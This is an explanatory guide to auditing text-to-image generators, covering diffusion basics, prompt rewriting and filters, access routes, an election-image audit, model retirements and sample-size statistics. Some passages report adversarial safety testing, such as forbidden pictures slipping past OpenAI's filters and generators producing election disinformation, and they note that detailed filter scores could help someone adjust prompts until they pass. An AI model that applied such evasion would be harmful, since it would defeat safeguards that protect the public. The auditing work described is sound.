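# Auditing text-to-image generators: methods, limits of access and tools

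## How text-to-image generators work and what an audit asks of them

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. For example, a user can type "a portrait of a lawyer" and the program will generate one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's products in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion.

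That five-word prompt doesn't specify the lawyer's sex, age, skin colour, clothes or surroundings, so the system has to fill them in. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey the research and report that neutral prompts tend to produce pictures heavily skewed towards particular groups. They also cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in real life.

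An audit is a planned test of a text-to-image generator's behaviour, which the auditor reports in enough detail for others to check. The audit is independent if the provider, the company that runs the generator, neither carries out nor controls the audit.

OpenAI and Google dominate the news about these systems in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that the two traded first place on a ranking of image models early in the year, until OpenAI's Images 2.0 took a clear lead in April. OpenAI's current system is Images 2.6. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for more accurate edits* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google began moving its image editor, Google Pics, to the Nano Banana 2.1 model on 16 November. Three weeks later, *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) announced that model's successor.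 The chatbot Grok also generates images. Other models, such as Flux-2-Dev from Black Forest Labs, have open weights, which are files that anyone can download and run on their own machine.

Auditors struggle to keep up with this pace. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. OpenAI set DALL-E 3's retirement for 12 May 2026, and by late April GPT-Image-1.5 was no longer the company's default model.

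### From noise to picture

The best-documented way of making the picture is diffusion. Training starts from a huge collection of pictures with captions. A program takes one picture and mixes it with random noise, like the snow on an untuned television:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The picture is nearly clean when b is close to 0 and almost entirely noise when b is close to 1. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, at every level of noise.

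To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates what to take away so that the rest looks more like a picture matching the text, even though there is no original picture under the noise. The program removes part of what the network estimated, feeds the result back in, and repeats the process, typically a few dozen times. The early rounds set the broad layout, such as the position of a head or a dark jacket, and the later ones fill in cloth, skin and hair.

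A text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that guide the network in every round. Many models save computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weights models, compressed a 512-by-512-pixel picture to one forty-eighth as many numbers.

According to Smith and colleagues, bias can enter at each of these places. An encoder that ties "doctor" mainly to men skews the result before the first round begins. The main network often exaggerates the imbalances in its training pictures. Compression may lose fine detail that matters more for some groups than others, such as people with particular skin tones. This last point is the survey's own analysis and is not backed by measurements.

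The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, the program produces the same picture, apart from small differences between machines. With a new seed, a prompt for a lawyer produces a different picture. An auditor who controls the seed can let others reproduce a result. The auditor can also keep the seed fixed and change "lawyer" to "nurse" in the prompt, so that any change in the picture comes from that word.

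The guidance scale sets how strongly the text steers the image. In each round the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and combines the two estimates:

estimate used = E(empty) + w × (E(prompt) − E(empty))

Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the program uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1, it pushes the picture beyond that estimate, further from the one it would make without a prompt. A common default for Stable Diffusion is about 7.5. Higher values give pictures that fit the text more closely but resemble one another more, so a hundred portraits of lawyers made at w = 12 can look more uniform than a hundred made by the same model at w = 3. A bias figure for a diffusion model therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the guidance scale.

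Some newer models instead use flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise to picture rather than the noise itself. Smith and colleagues find that the overall architecture and the places where bias enters are the same. A bigger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into its chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive and embedded in the architecture of GPT-4o, which handles text and images together. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, much as a chatbot produces text. Google's image models are likewise "built on Gemini", its general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*. OpenAI declined to tell The Next Web whether Images 2.0 used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, so an outsider testing that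 system cannot know whether it has a guidance scale.

### One request through a deployed system

The image model is the trained network that turns text into a picture. Customers use a deployed system, which combines the image model with the filters, prompt rewriting and settings the provider adds. A request for a lawyer's portrait passes through several stages in that system, most of which the customer cannot see.

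The prompt first goes through an input check. In the system that OpenAI released in September, a language model tests each request against company policy before the image model receives it, and a second program then checks all the text and any uploaded pictures, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). (A system card is a provider's own account of a system's risks and tests.) In ChatGPT, the chat model can also decline to start the image tool. "A portrait of a lawyer" should pass all these checks.

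The next step is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the request. In an invented example, a five-word request might become "a confident middle-aged man in a charcoal suit, standing before shelves of leather-bound law books, soft window light", with the man, his age and the books all added by the language model. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, OpenAI had GPT-4o rewrite DALL-E prompts to make them more detailed, and people comparing the pictures preferred the results. Prompt revision continued after OpenAI switched to making images inside the chat model, and Urman and colleagues collected revised prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 a year later. OpenAI says that in the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, the system can also search the web and develop a basic prompt before making the final picture.

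The image model then makes the portrait from the revised text. In an output check, OpenAI's safety model examines the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks policy. A picture that passes appears on the screen, with a record of its origin in the file and an invisible watermark in the image.

Users see only the prompt they typed and the image they got. If a check blocks the request, they see that no image came back, which auditors count as a refusal whichever part of the system caused it. Urman and colleagues note that users typically cannot turn off prompt revision and that the web interfaces don't show the revised prompt. The application programming interface (API), which programs use to send requests, does show it. But Urman and colleagues chose their three systems for that reason, so other providers may show less.

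An auditor who downloads an open-weights model and examines its pictures of lawyers learns about that model, but cannot assume the findings hold for a product that rewrites every prompt first. Testing ChatGPT in the same way shows what its users get, but not which stage of the system is responsible. To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues gave both original and revised prompts to two open models with no rewriting step, Flux-2-Dev and SDXL Lightning, and kept all other settings equal. Any difference between the two sets of pictures then had to come from the rewriting, which they found added cultural stereotypes. They conclude that auditors must test the system as deployed. That is right for audits of what the public receives, though their own experiment needed image models without a rewriting step to find the cause.

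### The questions an auditor can ask

Much of the published work concerns representational bias, meaning systematic patterns in how groups or places appear, go missing or are stereotyped. The simplest way to measure it is to count, but a count needs a benchmark. One study covered in the survey by Smith and colleagues compared generated pictures with US workforce statistics and found only 8 of 43 occupations within 5% of the real figures. An auditor who wants equal numbers of men and women in every job would fail a system that matched those statistics. Smith and colleagues criticize most audits for naming an ideal and measuring the distance from it without specifying how much distance is acceptable.

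Counts also miss a lot. In other studies they cite, the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin, and "boy feeding woman" produced a woman feeding a boy. One system refused to produce a photo of a person with bipolar disorder, so refusals can also be biased.

The standard for harmful or illegal output, by contrast, comes from written rules. OpenAI tests for its own categories, which include sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and self-harm. Legal limits differ from these and vary by country, so an auditor has to state whether an image broke the provider's policy, a statute or both.

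An otherwise harmless scene can become damaging when it shows a real person. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people and events. The auditor has to establish both that the person is recognisable and that the picture shows them somewhere they never were.

An auditor may also look for copies of protected works, such as a near-duplicate of a photograph from the training data or a film studio's character, but needs the original for comparison. OpenAI describes its training data only broadly, as public material from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users and its own trainers. Outsiders can therefore find copies only of works they think to look for. A court decides whether a close resemblance breaks the law.

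Finally, an auditor can test whether a provider's announced safeguards work. OpenAI has published some results from its own testing, in which it wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. For Sunburst, the more precise of its two September models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked 21.9%. The remaining 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. That share was 1.41% for Flare, the faster September model, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0.

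OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant, although the results look like progress. Some categories probably contain few prompts. For extremism, the share fell from 2.56% to zero, and all the percentages in that category fit a test of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement is one picture. The system card does not include the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. An independent audit of the same safeguards would need its own prompts and judgement of what counts as a failure.

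### Possible is not the same as common

Suppose someone asks for a portrait of a lawyer, gets a man stuffing banknotes into a briefcase, and posts it online. If the picture is genuine, it shows that the system can answer this prompt with a corrupt lawyer, but not how often it does. The system might do it half the time, or the user might have asked three hundred times and posted only the most striking result. With 4 billion pictures a week, even a one-in-a-million result turns up about 4,000 times a week, enough to fill a social media feed.

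The number of pictures an audit needs depends on the claim it tests. If a provider promises that its system never produces sexual images of children, one such image disproves the promise. Testing whether the system stereotypes lawyers takes many pictures from the same prompt, because that claim is about frequency.

An outside auditor can estimate how often a prompt produces a given result by sending it many times. How often that result occurs in real use also depends on what people ask for, so to estimate that, the auditor needs the provider's records or a good sample of the pictures users have made. For example, multiplying OpenAI's 1.09% by 4 billion pictures a week would not give the number of forbidden pictures, because the company wrote those test prompts to cause trouble and warns that the results do not show how often such prompts arise in practice.

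## Ways into a generator: app, API, reseller and downloaded model

An auditor who wants to know how often a system draws a lawyer as a man needs hundreds of pictures from it. There are four common ways to get them. The auditor can type prompts into a chat or web app, or write a program that sends them to the provider's official API. If the provider has no API, an outside company may offer to relay the requests. The auditor can also download an open-weights model and run it without the provider.

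The choice of access route affects whether anyone can check the audit later. A recorded seed lets another person recreate a picture. Without one, they can still check a claim like "85% of the lawyers were men" by sending the same prompts to the same version and seeing whether the frequencies match in a new set of pictures. Neither check is possible once that version is no longer available.

### What each route allows

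ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok make pictures inside a chat window. Midjourney has a website and a channel on the chat service Discord, where users type requests to a bot. In all of these, a person has to enter each prompt, wait, and save the result. The apps rarely let users choose an exact model version. Midjourney accepts a seed, which is unusual for a consumer product. The reseller EvoLink lists it among the settings users can add to a Midjourney prompt.

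Some audits of consumer products are small enough to do by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested 40 prompts about the 2024 US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator, and reported election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests (CCDH, 2024). One person could type that many prompts in a few days. Midjourney then pledged to block pictures of the presidential candidates, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reported that it still produced misleading images of them in 50% of tests. Tests this small are weak for ranking products, because with 40 prompts each, the difference between a 40% and a 50% failure rate is four prompts.

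An official API suits larger samples. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Create image*, a program can request up to ten pictures at a time and select a dated version of some models. The settings do not include a seed, so nobody can recreate a particular picture. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that when the company blocks a request, the error message may include the stage at which this happened (input, output or unknown) and a broad category such as harassment or violence. The company withholds its internal labels and scores.

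The same guide lists the price of a square picture from the model behind Images 2.0 as $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high. An audit of 8,700 pictures would cost about $52, $461 or $1,836, plus a small charge for the prompts. Many research groups could afford this, but the lower price gives them a reason to test low-quality pictures, which few customers would choose.

OpenAI's direct API channel does not return the revised prompt to auditors for current models. In its other API channel, a chat model rewrites the request and passes it to the image model, and OpenAI returns the rewritten text with the picture. xAI, the company behind Grok, also offers one channel in which its chat model writes the image prompt and another for customers who want to supply the exact prompt themselves.

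Midjourney has no official API, according to *8 Best Midjourney APIs & Their Cost (Working in 2026)* (Staniul, 2026). The company said in July 2025 that it was looking into one for businesses, according to *Does Midjourney have an API?* by Apiframe, a company that relays requests to Midjourney. Many unofficial services automate a web browser to send requests through the customer's own Midjourney account, which breaks Midjourney's terms and puts the account at risk. Apiframe instead manages the accounts itself and charges between 2 and 10 cents a request. An auditor who uses a relay can automate requests but has to trust that it sends the prompt unchanged, to the version it names, from an account with ordinary settings.

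With a downloaded model, the auditor controls nearly everything. They can keep the model file, record every seed and setting, and rerun the whole audit years later. Any filter or rewriting step is one they installed. The main expense is buying or renting a graphics card with enough memory.

| | Chat or web app | Official API | Unofficial relay | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate requests | No official way on Midjourney; otherwise by hand | Yes | Yes, often against the provider's terms | Yes |
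| Fix the seed | Yes on Midjourney, rarely elsewhere | Not with OpenAI | Sometimes, for Midjourney | Yes |
| Pin a model version | Rarely | For some models, until retirement | Only versions the relay offers | Yes |
| See the revised prompt | Usually not | With OpenAI, only when a chat model does the rewriting | Depends on the relay | No rewriting unless the auditor adds it |
| See why a request failed | A general message at most | With OpenAI, often the stage and a broad category | Hard to separate the relay's faults from the provider's | Yes, in the auditor's own logs |
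| Reproduce the result later | Rarely | Frequencies, until the model retires | Only while the relay and version last | Yes, with saved files and settings |

Price also affects which models auditors study. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) sent 150 prompts to each of three models and collected 100 pictures per prompt, or 45,000 in all. To limit the cost, they chose fast, cheap versions, such as Google's Imagen 4 Fast, over better and more expensive models from the same families. Their results may not hold for the more expensive models.

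### AlgorithmWatch's election audit

In spring 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested how three generators depicted politicians. The European Parliament election was due in June, and OpenAI had announced in January that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Kayser-Bril's report on the audit, *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, is unusually open about the compromises involved and says that a perfect audit would have been impossible.

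The team wrote four harmless, gender-neutral prompts about politicians, in English and German. One was "X gives a speech to a crowd". They replaced X with the name of each candidate in Germany from the main democratic parties. Between mid-March and mid-April, they sent the prompts to DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and Midjourney version 6, and collected 8,700 pictures. If each prompt ran once in each language on each generator, there were 24 pictures per candidate and about 360 candidates.

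Few of the pictures could have passed for the actual person. The generators often treated names as ordinary words, so prompts about Alexandra Geese sometimes produced geese. The pictures showed female politicians as young, white and thin, while the men were often in their fifties with a large chin and a beard. DALL·E 3 seemed to produce the most stereotyped pictures of the three. The generators put some women in headscarves based on their names alone. They also drew angry, almost violent people for some names, which Kayser-Bril treats as possible evidence of anti-Muslim bias.

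Only 40 pictures failed to appear, almost all for German prompts, and the team could not find out why. Even if every failure had come from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's system would have declined fewer than 2% of its share of the requests. By that measure, OpenAI did not keep its promise. But the team could see through the API that the system had changed a German prompt about Hannah Neumann, a real candidate, into one about "a blonde female politician". Replacing the name prevents a convincing deepfake, though it isn't the refusal OpenAI had announced.

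To automate the audit, the team reached Midjourney through a relay called ImagineAPI. This made thousands of requests practical but put another company between the auditor and the generator. When an image doesn't arrive, the cause could be Midjourney's filter, an account problem or a fault at the relay, so an auditor can't safely count every missing image as a refusal.

The team also kept only the first picture that Midjourney returned for each prompt. Midjourney normally makes four per basic request, according to Apiframe's *API Documentation*. If Midjourney supplied a third of the 8,700 pictures in the audit, the team discarded about 8,700 more. Keeping one picture per request treated the three generators alike, but the extra pictures would have shown how much the results vary. With only one picture for each prompt and candidate, nobody can tell whether a headscarf appears every time or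 appeared once by chance.

The third compromise, which weakened the audit most, was that AlgorithmWatch did no quantitative analysis of bias. Kayser-Bril said that age and gender are hard to judge from a picture, and race harder still, and that an automated tool would have made the problem worse. The team instead let readers browse the pictures and form their own view. The caution about race is fair, but without counts, "DALL·E seems to produce much more stereotypical images" remains an impression, and a later auditor cannot tell whether the pattern has grown or shrunk. Beards and headscarves are much easier to judge than race, and two people could have produced useful numbers on them by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen pictures.

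Smaller choices matter to anyone who reuses the data. The team turned on a "photographic" setting for Stable Diffusion, so its pictures do not show the model's default output. They also included a picture of Lenin that Midjourney had produced during a trial run for a prompt with a Russian-sounding name. Anyone counting results should leave it out, since the team picked it for being a striking example.

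On 23 April the team reran a smaller random sample of the prompts to see whether the companies had introduced new safeguards, and detected none. The check was sensible, but a small sample can only reveal a large change.

### Why API results may not hold for the app

Most people use these systems through an app, while most large audits use an API or a downloaded model. The app and the API may run different image models even when the names match. OpenAI's *chatgpt-image-latest* described the API model of that name as the "previous image model used in ChatGPT" and recommended a newer model to API customers. An auditor who assumed from the name that it was ChatGPT's current model would have published findings about a model that ChatGPT's users no longer had.

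Prompt rewriting can also differ between the API and the app. In OpenAI's chat-based API channel, the customer chooses the chat model that revises the prompt, whereas a ChatGPT user gets the one the product provides. Urman and colleagues called for testing systems as deployed, but they put together their own combination of GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, a small chat model. Their finding about stereotypes is solid for that pairing but less certain for ChatGPT, because a different chat model may add different details to "a living room in Italy".

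Filtering also differs between the app and the API. OpenAI's API customers can choose a less restrictive moderation setting, called "low". A program that calls the image model directly also bypasses the chat model, which can refuse requests in ChatGPT. The app may also draw on earlier messages in the conversation.

These differences can make an audit overstate or understate the harm that users see. A violent picture that an auditor obtained at the low setting might never reach a ChatGPT user. A test that skips the chat model will miss any stereotype that the chat model writes into a user's prompt.

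An auditor can measure the gap between the API and the app by collecting the main sample through the API and, in the same week, typing a few of the prompts into the app by hand. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures of lawyers from the API show men. If 78 of 100 from the app do, the API is a reasonable stand-in for the app on that prompt. If only 50 do, the auditor should either limit the conclusion to the API or collect more pictures from the app by hand.

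A downloaded model is further still from the popular apps, because OpenAI and Google do not release the models behind their main image products.

### Models that change or disappear

OpenAI released version 2.6 on 4 November 2026, about two months after its September image models, according to its *Changelog*. It promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model, compared with six months for its main text models. It will shut down the 21 April 2026 version of Images 2.0 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months later. Customers can sometimes negotiate with the sales team to keep a retired model running on dedicated machines.

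Google can give less notice. On 15 June 2026 it announced that it would shut down three versions of Imagen 4 nine weeks later, on 17 August. Google defines a shutdown as the point when a model is "completely turned off" and no longer accepts requests.

Academic research often takes longer than this. Urman and colleagues audited DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, and all three had passed their announced shutdown dates by 1 December 2026, about eight months after the team last collected data. Because the team published the revised prompts, others can still run them on the two open models and repeat the experiment on the effect of rewriting. But they can't use the original systems to revise a new prompt.

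The study by Mucher and colleagues would now be hard to repeat in full. Imagen 4 Fast was on Google's shutdown list, though the open-weights Stable Diffusion 3.5 remains usable. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to label the apparent race of the people in the pictures. In September 2026 Google limited access to its 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A new team without that history could still download Stable Diffusion and make the same kind of pictures, but could not label them with the same model.

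AlgorithmWatch's audit has the same problem. DALL·E 3 is no longer available through OpenAI's API, and the last way to use it in ChatGPT closed in August 2026. One of Apiframe's interfaces offers only Midjourney versions 6.1 and 7, but AlgorithmWatch tested version 6. Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 can still be downloaded, and someone who worked out exactly what the "photographic" setting did could repeat that third of the audit.

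A change of model under the same name is harder to notice than a shutdown. In June 2026 the reseller APIYI told customers to keep using their existing model names while it sent their requests to Google's newer releases (*Nano Banana Pro / 2 redirected to the GA versions from Jun 20*, 2026). APIYI said the quality was identical, but even if it was, an auditor's log from late June would attribute the final release's pictures to a preview model.

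Official providers also sometimes serve a different model from the one requested. In October Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, two text models, to their successors. An audit that was using either one to label pictures would have switched models partway through, and the auditors might not have known unless they read the release notes. Adobe corrected a wrong version name in its API for enlarging pictures, where customers who selected the "creative" model had been getting the "precise" one all along.

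Dated versions reduce this risk but don't remove it. In late November, OpenAI's list of supported models included dated versions for Images 2.0 and 2.5 but none for 2.6, its newest. A dated name also identifies only the image model. The safety filters and the chat model that rewrites prompts are separate programs, and the provider can update them on a different schedule. If refusals double between March and May while the image model stays the same, a changed filter is a likely explanation.

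An auditor can check whether a generator changes during the collection period by running the same twenty prompts from the test at the start, middle and end, with enough pictures each time to notice a shift. They should save the complete response to every request, including errors, with the date and time. They also need their own copies of the pictures, because services may not keep them. When OpenAI withdrew DALL·E from ChatGPT, users had until 30 August to download their images, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. The reseller Apiframe keeps finished files for 90 days, according to its model card, *Midjourney API*.

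### Why providers limit automation

Making pictures takes a lot of computing power. In March 2025 OpenAI limited image requests in ChatGPT because "our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that run the models), according to a Verge report listed in the encyclopedia article *GPT Image*. Google also cited capacity as its reason for restricting the 2.5 models. This argument is strongest for apps with a flat monthly fee, where one subscriber running a program could use as much computing power as thousands of ordinary customers. It's weaker for an API, since the auditor pays for each picture.

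Providers also worry about abuse, because a program that makes 8,700 pictures for an audit could also make 8,700 fake election photographs. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before using its image models, which it says is to ensure responsible use. It also asks businesses to assign each of their users a stable code so that it can detect abuse. Explaining refusals in detail is risky too, because someone could use a filter's exact scores to adjust a prompt until it passed.

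The third concern is that a competitor could copy the model by collecting a very large number of prompts and finished pictures and training its own model on them. To the provider, the early stages would look much like an audit, because both involve thousands of systematic requests from one account and little interest in any single picture. A provider could tell the two apart more easily if it knew who the auditors were and what they planned to collect.

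These are good reasons to limit how many pictures one person can make, but not for an app to leave out which version of the model made a picture. A dated version label would take almost no computing power and give little help to someone making fake photographs. It would at least let an auditor working by hand tell whether Tuesday's pictures came from the same model as Monday's.

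## Choosing prompts and deciding how many images to generate

Once auditors have access to a generator, they still have to decide which prompts to use and how many images to generate. Changing a few words in a prompt can shift a result by 20 percentage points, and so can random variation if the sample is small.

### Templates and paired prompts

Most audits of representational bias use a template, which is a sentence with one blank that the auditor fills from a list. Mucher and colleagues used the templates "A person who works as a X", "A person from X" and "A person with the last name X", and filled them with 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames respectively. Only the blank changes, so a difference between the pictures for "lawyer" and "nurse" comes either from the change of word or from chance. Other audits fill the blank with positive or negative traits to see which groups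 a system associates with them.

The words that fill a prompt template can be ambiguous. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion with 20 occupations and compared the pictures with US workforce statistics. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% of whom are women) or a maid (about 89%), so they used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew women in only 8% to 20% of the pictures, which is below all three figures. But a model that drew 50% women would have shown too many women if "cleaner" meant janitor and too few if it meant maid.

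Paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail, can test whether a system follows some requests better than others. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in sets of three, such as "A person sprinting on a track field" and the same sentence with "a Black person" or "a White person". The neutral prompt shows what the model draws by default, and the other two show whether it follows a specific request. In scenes where all three pictures Qwen-Image made from the neutral prompt matched the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. For the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled picture. A template would have shown that Qwen-Image draws movers as men, but not that users have trouble correcting it.

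If auditors can set the seed, using the same one for both prompts in a pair removes some of the chance variation, so they need fewer images for the comparison.

A prompt can also describe two people and leave open which of them has a certain trait. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) used 140 prompts of this kind, ten in English and ten in Korean for each of seven categories such as age, disability and religion. These prompts test which person the generator gives the trait to, and a portrait of one person cannot show that.

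### Wording, language and style

Two prompts that seem equivalent can produce quite different images. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew an "artist" as a man 58% of the time. When they added "focusing intently", the share rose to 79%. With "ethereally beautiful" instead, 84% of the artists were women.

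Smaller changes in wording can also affect the results. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) used prompts that requested an object, such as a car, "for" a particular group. Changing "for" to "designed for" lowered one of its bias scores by 10.6% in the most severe cases.

Gupta and Brown therefore recommend testing at least three to five phrasings. Their five include "a photo of a X", "a person working as a X" and "a headshot of a X". Results are easier to interpret if the phrasings differ in one respect at a time. The benchmark in *KG-FairDiff* (2026) pairs "Generate an image of a X" with a request for a close-up of a smiling group of people in the same job. If the second prompt produces more women, the cause could be the smiles, the group or the close-up.

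Translating a prompt can change its meaning. The English word "lawyer" fits a man or a woman, but a German prompt has to use the masculine "Anwalt", the feminine "Anwältin" or a neutral phrase that ordinary users may rarely type. The system may also handle prompts differently depending on their language. In AlgorithmWatch's audit, nearly all the missing pictures were for German prompts.

Style instructions make pictures easier to label but narrow what the audit can find. Mucher and colleagues added a long instruction to every prompt, asking for "exactly one person looking directly at the camera" with a neutral expression and a clean background, like an ID photo. This made race and skin tone easier to classify. It also removed the offices, tools and other people that would show whether a system draws some groups as bosses and others as assistants. The instruction may also affect who appears,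 which they could have checked by running some prompts without it.

### How many pictures one prompt needs

Each new picture of a lawyer is like a toss of a weighted coin. If the system draws a man with probability p, and the auditor makes n independent pictures, the share of men in the sample will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, a distance called the margin of error. The margin is widest when the true share is 50%, where it is about ±31 percentage points for 10 images, ±18 for 30, ±10 for 100 and ±3 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

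If 7 of 10 pictures show men, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 90%. Gupta and Brown made 20 pictures of nurses with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and 35% showed men. The margin of error was ±21 points, so we can't tell from this test whether that system usually draws nurses as women. They rightly call this part of their study preliminary.

The formula fails when every picture comes out the same. Ten men in ten pictures would give a margin of zero, but a system that draws a woman a quarter of the time would still produce ten men in about 6% of such samples. As a rule of thumb, a result that never appears in n pictures could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. An auditor who makes 300 pictures and finds no forbidden ones can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not a rate of 0.1%.

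Comparing two prompts or two systems takes more pictures, because both shares are uncertain:

pictures for each = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 385 images for each prompt, or 770 in all. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes about 91 for each prompt, and 45% from 50% takes more than 1,500 for each.

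All these figures assume that the pictures are independent. If a provider rewrites a prompt once and then makes ten pictures from the new text, an added word such as "businessman" affects all ten. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between pictures from the same request, 100 pictures made ten at a time provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Sending a separate request for each picture avoids this problem.

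Earlier audits chose very different numbers. Mucher and colleagues list nine of them, and the margins below follow from the formula:

| Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Margin for one prompt at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,016 | 6 | ±40 points |
| 105 | 10 | ±31 |
| 18 | 20 | ±22 |
| 146 | 30 | ±18 |
| 93 | 50 | ±14 |
| 10 | 100 | ±10 |
| 8 | 300 | ±6 |
| 14 | 300 | ±6 |
| 40 | 10,000 | ±1 |

Six images per prompt provide almost no information about how a system depicts any one occupation, but averaging across 1,016 prompts can estimate an overall share with a margin of error below ±2 percentage points. The audit with 10,000 images per prompt gives extremely precise estimates for 40 prompts, more precise than most questions about bias require.

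### Why many pictures don't replace many prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a system draws lawyers in general, whatever words people use. The true share of men differs between phrasings, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of τ. For m phrasings with n pictures each, the standard error of the average is roughly:

√(τ²/m + p(1 − p)/(m × n))

If τ is 10 points and p is 0.5, generating 1,000 pictures from one phrasing gives a margin of about ±20 points. A million pictures would barely change that, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of phrasing. Splitting the same 1,000 pictures across 20 phrasings, with 50 pictures each, reduces the margin to about ±5 points. Repeating one prompt is better only when the claim is about that exact prompt.

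Estimating τ also requires a fairly large sample. Gupta and Brown report that the share of men varied between their phrasings by an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest, and conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. But they made only 20 pictures per phrasing for each occupation. If the true share is 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points in samples of that size. Using the same 20 seeds throughout should have reduced this somewhat, but much of the 9.6 could still be noise, while the 13.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

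Testing more prompts also raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests 150 prompts against census figures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect seven or eight "biased" results even from a system that matches the census perfectly. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each prompt would need a p-value below 0.00033. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference.) A threshold this strict misses many real differences.

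Gupta and Brown used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m, and so on, where m is now the number of tests. The auditor then accepts the last result whose p-value falls below its threshold, along with every result ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false. Nine of Gupta and Brown's ten tests passed.

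The study has 80 combinations of occupation and model, so a reader might pick out results that those ten tests don't cover. The most striking results are probably partly due to luck. The largest gaps, at around 60 points, are far too large to be explained by chance alone, but if the gaps were smaller, the largest would often shrink in a new sample. An auditor can guard against this by naming the main comparisons in advance and generating new images to check any surprising result before publishing it.

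### From a design to a bill

The size of an audit is a multiplication:

pictures = words in the blank × phrasings × languages × systems × pictures per prompt

Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images (20 × 5 × 1 × 4 × 20) for their main study, all on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. An auditor using a commercial API has to pay for each image and wait in a queue.

OpenAI limits how many pictures a customer can make per minute and raises the limit as the customer spends more. For the model behind Images 2.0, WaveSpeed, a reseller, described a ceiling of five a minute for customers in Tier 1, and Dora (2026), in *GPT Image 2 Rate Limits in 2026*, gave 20 a minute for Tier 2. These tiers may have changed, since OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* now lists one called "Build". The table applies those two speeds and the prices for square pictures to one system:

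| Design | Pictures | Low quality | Medium | High | Time at 5 a minute | Time at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 occupations × 5 phrasings × 20 | 2,000 | $12 | $106 | $422 | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 150 prompts × 100 | 15,000 | $90 | $795 | $3,165 | 50 hours | 13 hours |
| 150 prompts × 385 | 57,750 | $347 | $3,061 | $12,185 | 8 days | 2 days |
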